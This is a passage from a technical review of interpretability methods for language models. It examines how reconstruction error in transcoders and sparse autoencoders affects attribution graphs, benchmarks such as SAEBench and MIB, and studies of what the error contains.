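With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearities left are those of the latents, so each latent's value before its nonlinearity is a sum of contributions from token embeddings, earlier latents and errors. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which ends at the logits of the likely next tokens.

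Error nodes in an attribution graph have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error node stops there. In their circuits, Marks and colleagues scored edges into error nodes and could therefore see what influenced an error.

In the real model, the error depends on earlier layers, because both y and ŷ do. Suppose an early latent adds 2 units to the correct token's logit, 1.4 through later latents and 0.6 through MLP computation that the transcoder doesn't capture. The graph shows only the 1.4 units. Freezing the errors therefore hides what causes them and can make earlier latents look less important than they are.

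Sometimes error nodes leave very little to trace. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find what had activated the latents involved in the refusal. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs. They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow comes from errors.

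### Replacement and graph completeness

Ameisen and colleagues measure the error's share with two scores, which Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, also use and define in words:

- The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by their strength, that run from the prompt's embeddings to the output entirely through latents.
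- The completeness score is the fraction of nodes' inputs that come from latents or embeddings instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

This is a third use of the word, besides circuit completeness and a complete basis, so we can call the new score graph completeness. Its ideal value is 1, while the ideal value of circuit completeness is 0.

To calculate the scores, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Here is a graph with one embedding, two latents and one output:

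| Node | Edges entering it | Shares | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | Embedding 4, error −1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Latent B | Latent A 3, error 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Output | Latent B 6, latent A 2, error 2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 1 (by definition) |

Latent A has an influence of 0.20 directly and 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 through latent B, for a total of 0.65. The embedding supplies 80 percent of latent A's input, so the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52. The other 0.48 starts at error nodes. Graph completeness is

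(0.80 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.65) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) = 0.79.

The replacement score is much lower than graph completeness because a path counts only if it avoids errors at every step. If errors supply 20 percent of each node's input, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64 percent of its strength and a five-step path keeps 33 percent. Graph completeness stays at 0.8 in both cases.

Both scores can also understate the error's share because they use absolute values. Contributions of opposite sign can cancel inside an error node but not between separate latents.

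### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, whose latents predict the MLP output of their own layer only. Over 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graph scores more than any other change in method. Adding latents also helped, but with diminishing returns. They give exact scores for one of their graphs, in which the model predicts the word "telephone", using 10 million latents of each kind:

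| Transcoder | Graph completeness | Replacement score | Influence that starts at errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness score, so errors supply about the same share of a typical node's input. The large difference in their replacement scores probably comes from their different path lengths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

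Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match how the model computes its answer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapsed them into latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the cross-layer transcoder a different causal structure from the original model. If the model does strengthen the signal layer by layer, the cross-layer graph is less accurate in this respect, despite its better replacement score.

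### Where the weakly active neurons go

For the neuron baseline in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero and built graphs from the rest. They chose a threshold at which the neurons were about as interpretable as the latents of their smallest transcoders, according to automated tests. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than thresholded neurons on the trade-offs between reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability.

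Cutting the neurons in this way means they are no longer a complete basis. If hᵢ is a neuron's activation and wᵢ the direction it writes to, the MLP output splits into two parts:

y = (sum of hᵢwᵢ above the threshold) + (sum of hᵢwᵢ below it)

*Circuit Tracing* doesn't state where the second part goes in the graphs. It presumably becomes the error, because a local replacement model has to reproduce the original output and no other node can hold this part. This fits with *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, where the replacement score of neuron graphs reaches 1 when all the neurons are kept.

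The neurons' error therefore comes from the threshold. Unlike a transcoder's error, it is a sum of known neurons, so a researcher could put any of them back into the graph and trace its inputs.

A threshold on activation can also remove neurons with large effects. With a threshold of 1, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.1 stays in the graph, though its effect is only about 0.3. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 4 is removed, and its effect of about 2 becomes part of the error.

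Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline, which is to apply their gradient-based tracing method to all the neurons instead of the cross-layer transcoder. The comparison that Ameisen and colleagues do report shows that transcoders are better than neurons chosen by activation. It can't show whether transcoders are better than neurons chosen by attribution, the method Arora and colleagues used to find their small circuits in the MLP activations.

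A consistent threshold would remove the weak activations of both neurons and latents. Removing those of neurons is reasonable, since an activation arguably belongs with the error if nobody can interpret it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's, but that neurons are noticeably harder to interpret over their full range of activations. However, Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations of latents are often polysemantic too, and those stay in the graph as latents.

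Their method for pruning graphs suggests a fairer comparison. When they remove nodes to make a graph readable, they count the removed nodes as errors. One acronym prompt gave these results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A full neuron graph would start with a completeness of 1, which would fall with each neuron removed, while a transcoder graph would start lower because of its reconstruction error. Comparing them at the same number of nodes would penalize both for everything they leave out. To make the error equally coarse in both, the researcher would also have to merge the removed neurons at each layer and token position into one node.

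*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* comes close to this test by comparing replacement scores on 30 prompts, with equal numbers of active units per token. Between about 10 and 100 active units, transcoders from the public Gemma Scope collection scored higher than MLPs reduced to their most active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

The same study found that a larger reconstruction error doesn't always change the model's predictions more. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B left more than 100 percent of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Adding a single linear map, trained to correct the pruned output, brought the model's next-token predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the unexplained variance was still substantially higher than with transcoders. The trained map isn't part of the original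 model and may partly compensate for the missing neurons. But the result suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on the model's predictions.

### Error shares in newer graphs

Two projects report both scores for cross-layer transcoders on open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training these transcoders, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of limiting how many latents are active.

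| Source | Model | Unexplained variance | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | 20–30% | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27–32% | about 0.89–0.90 | about 0.58–0.62 |

About 20 percent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes in the first project and about 40 percent in the second, even though errors supply only 5 to 11 percent of the inputs to a typical influential node. The projects used different models, so the difference between 20 and 40 percent doesn't show which transcoders are better.

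An average error can also hide which layers are likely to make a trace fail. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active latents in each of 36 layers, the unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers but over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Their own method divides the same total of 360 active latents among the layers and gives more to the difficult ones, but this reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

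A smaller reconstruction error usually improves the graph scores, but not always. Der and colleagues built graphs from SAEs at four layers of a Qwen model and compared ordinary SAEs with a nested version, in which some latents also have to describe a whole turn of a conversation. The nested SAE had a slightly larger error (16.7 percent against 16.2 in a test at one layer) but scored higher on both replacement and completeness. Both scores also rose with conversation length, and the researchers haven't established why. Scores from different sets of prompts may therefore not be comparable.

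### Little error but a different mechanism

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a graph is right, because a transcoder can predict the correct output through a different computation from the original network's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units.

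Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detects this input and produces the full output. The original network has no such unit. The transcoder memorises the input because using one latent instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty.

To see why this matters, take a simplified version of that latent, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes its value to the first three outputs, and suppose no other latent is active:

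| First three inputs | Correct output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The error is zero on the repeated input, so a graph for that input would have perfect replacement and completeness scores. But it would attribute each output to all three inputs, even though only one of them matters.

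Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and its Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent but left some other latents slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

Some evidence suggests that real models have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed their research model and its local replacement model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in roughly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph scores can't measure this divergence because the two models match exactly before the perturbation.

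*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B. In the later layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's match came from latents that closely resemble single neurons. The remaining latents may represent real concepts, but they are weaker evidence of how the MLP computes its output.

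Neuron graphs avoid this risk because their units are the model's own neurons, although methods such as RelP still approximate the nonlinear steps between them.

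## How SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark treat the error

In the comparisons so far, each group of researchers chose its own rule for the error, but two shared benchmarks fix the rules in advance. SAEBench runs eight tests on an SAE, covering how well it reconstructs activations and how well its latents detect and separate concepts. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

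Neither benchmark counts the error as a node. SAEBench doesn't have a single policy for it either, as the details that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give in *SAEBench* make clear:

| SAEBench test | What it measures | Treatment of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction | Dropped |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept | Never used |
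| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts when it is active | Never used |
| Feature absorption | Whether a concept's main latent misses cases that other latents cover | Left out of the score |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes a classifier's bias | Kept at no cost |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one concept's latents spares related concepts | Kept at no cost |
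| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact and spares others | Dropped |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous knowledge | Not specified |

### Loss recovered

Let H(orig) be the model's average loss at predicting the next token, H(SAE) its loss when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x, and H(zero) its loss when x is set to zero. Then

loss recovered = (H(SAE) − H(zero)) / (H(orig) − H(zero)).

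This score uses the faithfulness formula with prediction loss as the metric, zero ablation as the baseline, and a "circuit" that contains every latent at one site but not the error. All the neurons at the site together would always score 1. An SAE usually scores less than 1, and the shortfall measures how much dropping the error worsens prediction.

The penalty is mild, though, because setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that the denominator is very large. Suppose the loss is 2.5 for the original model, 12.5 with zero ablation and 3.0 with the SAE. Loss recovered is then 9.5/10 = 0.95, a high score, even though the rise of 0.5 in the loss means that the model's probability for the correct token falls by about 39 percent (in the geometric mean). The residual stream SAEs in Pythia-70M raised the loss by about this much at a single layer. SAEBench also tests one layer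 at a time, so it doesn't measure how errors build up across the several layers of a circuit.

SAEBench includes one complete basis in all its charts, the principal components of the residual stream, which are perpendicular directions ordered by the variance they explain. Karvonen and colleagues treat every component as a latent, so the reconstruction is perfect, but nearly all the components are active on every token. An earlier *SAEBench* post by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gives 2,304 components for Gemma-2-2B, while the SAEs in the benchmark have between about 20 and 1,000 active latents. A more informative comparison would keep only the 100 largest components, or the 100 largest neurons, on each token and include the resulting reconstruction error.

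### Tests that only read the latents

For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues run labelled texts through the SAE and average each latent's activation over the tokens. They pick the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as a particular profession. They then train a classifier on only those latents, so it uses neither the reconstruction nor the error.

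Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed how little reconstruction matters here. He shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent wrote the direction of some other latent. This ruins the reconstruction but does not change the latents' activations.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 |
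| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR (10 latents ablated) | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10 latents ablated) | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

So an SAE can have a very large reconstruction error and still score normally on the first two tests. These tests fairly measure whether individual latents track concepts, but they don't show whether the latents together account for what the model computes.

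The absorption test also leaves out the error, though less obviously. Absorption occurs when, for example, a latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a latent for "short" already covers it. The test measures how much of the activation along the "starts with S" direction comes from the main latents and how much comes from other latents. The absorption score is the other latents' share of the total from all latents, so any part of the concept that ends up in the error doesn't count as absorbed. Suppose the activation has 10 units in this direction, of which the main latent supplies 6, other latents 1 and the error 3. The score is 1/7, or 14 percent, even though the main latent misses 40 percent of the signal.

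### Tests that edit the latents

SCR and TPP come from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). SCR automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed a profession classifier's reliance on gender. It scores each latent by how strongly its decoder direction affects a gender classifier, multiplied by how much its average activation differs between men and women, then sets the n highest-scoring latents to zero. The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement in profession accuracy that this achieves. A score of 1 would mean the classifier is as accurate as one trained on unbiased data.

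In SAEBench, the researchers add the original error back after the ablation, because a large error could otherwise have destabilising side effects. If S is the set of ablated latents, the classifier receives

x̂ − [sum of fᵢvᵢ over S] + ε = x − [sum of fᵢvᵢ over S].

When no latents are ablated, the classifier receives x, so a poor reconstruction doesn't reduce its starting accuracy. But any information about gender in the error remains after the latents are ablated, which puts the latents at a disadvantage, as in the earlier tests that ablated circuits. The latents' decoder directions still affect the scores, which is why shuffling them reduced the scores to almost zero.

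For the public Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin found average SCR scores of 0.29 with 10 latents ablated, 0.41 with 50 and 0.30 with 500. Information left in the error might explain why the score stays well below 1, but not why it falls between 50 and 500 latents, because the error is the same however many latents are ablated. The larger ablations probably also remove information about profession.

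TPP applies the same method to several related classes, such as five professions. The researchers ablate one profession's latents, again leaving the error in place, and measure how much more this lowers the accuracy of that profession's classifier than the accuracy of the others.

But neither score is a reliable measure of SAE quality. Chanin found that both fell during training when 500 latents were ablated, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. He also tested the metrics on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations built from known directions. An ideal SAE, whose latents perfectly matched 4,096 of the 16,384 true directions, got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

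That ideal SAE still has a reconstruction error, because the other 12,288 directions have no latent. A large error can therefore occur even when all the latents are correct, and may only mean that the SAE has too few of them.

RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model without changing others. For example, they try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while keeping the language it associates with Paris. They copy the latent activations selected by a trained mask from "Tokyo" to "Paris", decode the result and put it into the residual stream. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

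Karvonen and colleagues drop the error here because adding it back often reduced the score by about 0.02. Chanin's repeated runs suggest that differences above roughly 0.004 are reliable for one of the public SAEs, so a difference of 0.02 is small but probably real. Dropping the error also does less damage here than in the loss recovered test, because the edit affects only the last token of the name.

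For unlearning, SAEBench sets latents associated with dangerous biology to negative values whenever they activate. It doesn't specify whether it adds the reconstruction error back. It probably does, since it only accepts settings that preserve at least 99 percent of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions, and leaving the error out would make this harder.

### What SAEBench's baselines show

SAEBench includes few comparisons with neurons. The next table compares its non-SAE baselines with the scores Chanin measured for two public SAEs, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

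| Test | SAE latents | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one unit | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.65 for residual stream coordinates |
| Automated interpretability | 0.82, 0.84 | Clearly lower for MLP neurons, principal components and residual stream coordinates |
| RAVEL | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.87 for supervised directions |

(Karvonen and colleagues don't state the number of coordinates behind the 0.65, but their analysis focuses on k = 1.)

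A single latent thus identifies a concept better than a single coordinate of the residual stream. Some of this advantage may come from having more candidates, because the researchers pick the best of at least 16,000 latents but the best of only 2,304 coordinates. In Chanin's tests with five latents, even an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the usual number of active latents, scored 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the real SAE.

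A complete basis tends to do better than SAE latents when the classifier can use every unit, although it does worse when the classifier can use only one. Karvonen and colleagues report that a classifier using the whole residual stream of Pythia-1B reaches 94 percent accuracy. Chanin notes that, in other research, probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when training data were scarce or mislabelled.

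Only the interpretability scores in SAEBench cover MLP neurons. A language model writes a description of each unit and uses it to predict which of 14 passages activate the unit. Ten of the passages are random. If none of those ten activates the unit, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right in 10 of 14 cases and scores 0.71. The random SAE scored 0.69, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.1 higher than a random SAE's. Latents still score higher than MLP neurons, which agrees with the human ratings from Pythia-70M, although those ratings used output coordinates.

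These results support the claim that latents are easier to interpret one at a time. But no SAEBench test measures how many units a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness, so the benchmark can't show whether latents give smaller circuits than a complete basis.

### Swapping features in MIB

MIB measures circuit size, but only for circuits made of the model's own components and the connections between them, not SAE latents. Its circuit track ranks methods by the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows. This track uses no SAE, so there is no reconstruction error to count. SAEs appear in the other track, which tests whether a method can locate a causal variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

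A method in this track has to turn an activation into features and identify which of them hold the variable. The test then runs the model on one input, replaces those features with their values from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, if the features hold the answer's position, the model should now choose the option at the position of the second input's answer.

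With neurons as the features, the rest of the activation simply stays as it was. With SAE latents, MIB also has to deal with the error, and it adds back the error from the original input. Let x be the original activation, s the activation on the second input, and S the set of swapped latents. The model then receives

x′ = [sum of fᵢ(s)vᵢ over S] + [sum of fᵢ(x)vᵢ over the other latents] + b + ε(x)

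= x + [sum of (fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(x))vᵢ over S].

The second line follows because the unswapped latents, the offset and the error are all parts of x. The swap therefore changes x only along the decoder directions of the chosen latents, and a poor reconstruction does no damage by itself. However, any information about the variable in the error still comes from the original input and pushes the model towards its original answer.

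This puts a limit on what latents can achieve. Swapping all the neurons gives exactly s. Swapping all the latents gives

x′ = x̂(s) + ε(x) = s + ε(x) − ε(s).

In the two-dimensional example used earlier, x = (3, 1), s = (1, 2), and the single latent has direction (0.8, 0.6).

| What the researcher swaps | Activation passed on | Distance from s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 2.24 |
| Both neurons | (1, 2) | 0 |
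| The latent, with the original error kept | (2.2, 0.4) | 2.00 |
| The latent, with the error dropped | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.00 |
| The latent and the error | (1, 2) | 0 |

Keeping the original error nearly cancels the swap in this example, which is extreme because the error points in opposite directions on the two inputs. If the two errors were perpendicular and equally long, keeping the original one would leave the result about 1.4 times as far from s as dropping it would. If they were identical, keeping it would give exactly s. Because keeping the original error can work against a swap, it may explain why the RAVEL scores in SAEBench, which also come from a swap, were slightly better without the error. But dropping the error also removes information that the swap was supposed to leave alone.

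### Latents, neurons and supervised directions in MIB

Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than neurons for locating causal variables. Their neurons are the coordinates of the residual stream, the same kind of unit that did so badly in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses task examples to learn a rotation of the activation in which a few directions hold the variable.

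Keeping the original error limits the effect of swapping latents but not of swapping neurons, so it can't have inflated the latents' performance. It may have hidden a small advantage for latents. The difference of 0.02 on RAVEL suggests that the effect is modest, although that figure comes from another benchmark.

A more likely reason neurons did better here than in the Pythia-70M circuits is that this track doesn't reward using few units. A signal spread evenly over the coordinates makes a neuron circuit very large, but the swapping test doesn't penalize a method for selecting a thousand coordinates if the swap has the right effect. MIB's result is therefore compatible with the finding that latents are much sparser than residual stream coordinates, but it shows that this sparsity didn't make latents better at isolating the variables in the test.

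DAS also has no reconstruction error, because a rotation of a complete basis is still a complete basis. SAEBench's supervised baseline for RAVEL combines a version of DAS with a trained mask. It scores 0.87, about 0.17 higher than the two public SAEs, and that gap is many times larger than the effect of adding the error back. Part of the gap comes from training, since the supervised method has more parameters and Karvonen and colleagues trained it for ten passes through the data instead of two. But the gap still shows that some directions separate these facts better than the latents do, and using them adds no reconstruction error.

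Later entries to MIB have relied more on supervision. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used both MIB tracks. In the causal variable track, methods trained with nonlinear activation functions or small multilayer perceptrons improved substantially on earlier results. An SAE's encoder is also nonlinear, but the SAE is trained for reconstruction and sparsity, neither of which requires a latent to match the variable a researcher wants to change.

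## What the reconstruction error contains

How an error node should count depends partly on what it contains. It may contain features that a wider SAE would learn, replacing the node with several latents. Or it may contain something that no small set of directions can capture, so latent circuits will always leave some error. The evidence suggests that error nodes contain both, in proportions that vary between layers.

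### Error that levels off as SAEs get wider

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many widths on the residual stream of GPT-4. The error fell as a power of the number of latents, n, but the formula fitted much better with an added constant. For k active latents per token, they give

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

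The error is a fraction of what one would get by always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second term, the error floor, depends only on k. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Latents | Active per token | First term | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 16% | 18% | 34% |
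| 16.8 million | 128 | 5% | 18% | 23% |

With 32 active latents, making the SAE 128 times wider more than halves the first term, but the error still contains a fifth of the variance. Quadrupling the number of active latents barely lowers the error floor.

The floor applies to widths that are practical to train, and isn't a mathematical limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible activation. Such an SAE would explain nothing. It is unclear why the error falls so slowly at realistic widths.

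They guess that activations contain some unstructured noise. They trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors as a control, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the exponents relating error to width as about −0.04 for the noise and −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removes about 3 percent of the error on noise but 16 percent on real activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, for TopK codes with perpendicular directions, K active latents capture at most about K ln d / d of any variation spread evenly over d dimensions. For 50 latents and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, that is about 11 percent. Real SAEs have many more directions than dimensions and could do somewhat better, but most evenly spread variation would still end up in the error.

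Curvature is another possible cause. If activations lie on a curved surface, a few latents can match the flat plane that touches the surface at one point. The gap between the plane and the surface grows in proportion to the curvature and to the square of the distance from that point. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, always with 32 active latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On most of the curved surfaces, curvature best predicted the error of the widest SAEs, while the number of dimensions best predicted how quickly error fell as width increased.

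For Gemma 2, Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers. Within each of the two models they studied, layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. Six layers are weak evidence, and curvature and dimension rise together in real models, so most of the support for the argument comes from the artificial surfaces. If the argument is right, some of the error is structured information in a shape that one-dimensional latents cover inefficiently. This information would be more interesting than noise, but an SAE would not learn it any more easily.

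### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector itself. ("Dark matter" here means the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Other researchers use the phrase for the share of an attribution graph that runs through error nodes.) They fitted two linear regressions from the activation x, one to the squared length of the error ε and one to the whole vector:

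‖ε‖² ≈ a · x + constant

ε ≈ Bx + constant

Here a is a vector and B is a square matrix. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used Llama Scope's TopK SAEs. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 for fitting and the rest for testing.

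The first regression explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in squared error length. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the length of x or the model's loss on that token, did much worse except in the first few layers. The second regression explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector. Its accuracy fell as SAEs got wider or had more active latents.

Engels and colleagues call Bx (with its constant) the linear error and the rest of ε the nonlinear error. The activation is then a sum of three vectors:

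x = x̂ + linear error + nonlinear error.

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows where each kind can come from. Its single latent has direction (0.8, 0.6), and its activation is the dot product of that direction with x. The errors for x = (3, 1) and x = (1, 2) are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). One linear map predicts both exactly:

Bx = (0.36x₁ − 0.48x₂, −0.48x₁ + 0.64x₂).

All of this error is linear, because the SAE always fails to reconstruct the same direction. For x = (−1, 0), the dot product is −0.8, so ReLU sets the latent to zero and the whole activation becomes error. The same map predicts an error of (−0.36, 0.48), which leaves a nonlinear error of (−0.64, −0.48). This nonlinear error comes from ReLU setting the latent to zero, not from anything nonlinear in the activation.

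### What linear predictability does not show

Some of the linear error probably consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned, but the regression can't establish this. If an SAE is broken and its latents never activate, it always outputs its offset b. Its error is then x − b, which a linear map of x predicts perfectly, so the linear error contains everything in the activation, interpretable or not.

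Linear error can also include noise. If x varies randomly in directions that the SAE ignores, a linear map can copy that variation from x into the prediction. The regression therefore splits the error by whether a fixed linear map can recover it from x, not by whether it is meaningful.

A simple linear correction doesn't explain the result, though. SAE reconstructions are often too short, and those from Gemma Scope were about 10 percent shorter than x. If B were only restoring the missing length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

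The percentages for the error vector are averages over coordinates, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that such an average isn't the share of the total error explained. Suppose the error has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the regression explains 20 percent of the first and 80 percent of the second. The average is 50 percent, but the regression explains only 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 of the 10 units of variance, or 26 percent. The summary that about half of the error vector is linear is therefore rough.

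### Absent features and a constant remainder

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the linear error shrank as SAEs got wider with the number of active latents held fixed, but the variance in the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Wider SAEs learn more features, so Engels and colleagues infer that the features missing from narrower SAEs, which they call absent features, were in the linear part of the error.

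Their fit for layer 20, with about 60 active latents, puts the unexplained variance at 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317). For the SAE with about 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. Combining these two results and assuming that the nonlinear error stays constant gives a rough breakdown:

| Part of the variance in x | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12% | 3% |
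| Linear error that remains at any width | 3% | 3% |
| Nonlinear error | 16% | 16% |
| Total error | 31% | 22% |

On these numbers, features that wider SAEs would learn make up less than half of the narrower SAE's error and about a seventh of the wider one's. Most of the error that remains at a million latents is nonlinear.

The nonlinear error fell somewhat with width at other layers, namely layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, although few SAEs were available there to confirm the trend. Allowing more active latents also reduced it. The evidence that nonlinear error stays constant as width grows is therefore limited to some middle layers at fixed sparsity, and applying it to SAEs wider than any yet trained is an extrapolation.

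Wider SAEs also make their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a large SAE's squared error on each token quite accurately by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single number. So a circuit rebuilt with a wider SAE should have smaller error nodes, but probably at many of the same token positions.

### Do the two kinds of error differ?

Engels and colleagues ran several tests of whether their split is meaningful. In one, they repeated the length regression on each part separately, reasoning that the squared length of a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should be easy to predict. For example, suppose x is the sum of two features, one contributing either 0 or 3 along the first axis and the other either 0 or 2 along the second. With a = (3, 2), the dot product a · x is 9 when only the first feature is present, 4 when only the second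 is, and 13 when both are, which equals the squared length of x each time.

Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of x was almost perfectly predictable, and the squared length of the linear error was more predictable than that of the nonlinear error. This fits the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

They also trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error from a 16,000-latent SAE at layer 20, and another on the nonlinear part. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the variance in the linear error unexplained and 59 percent in the nonlinear error. In an automated interpretability test of 1,000 latents from each new SAE, the linear-error latents scored about 5 percentage points higher.

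These differences are consistent in direction but small. An SAE explained less than half of either part, and the latents it found in the nonlinear error were only slightly harder to describe than those it found in the linear error. The two parts seem to differ more in the proportions of what they contain than in kind. They also did similar damage to the model's predictions, which recovered roughly in proportion to a part's size when the researchers added that part back to the reconstruction.

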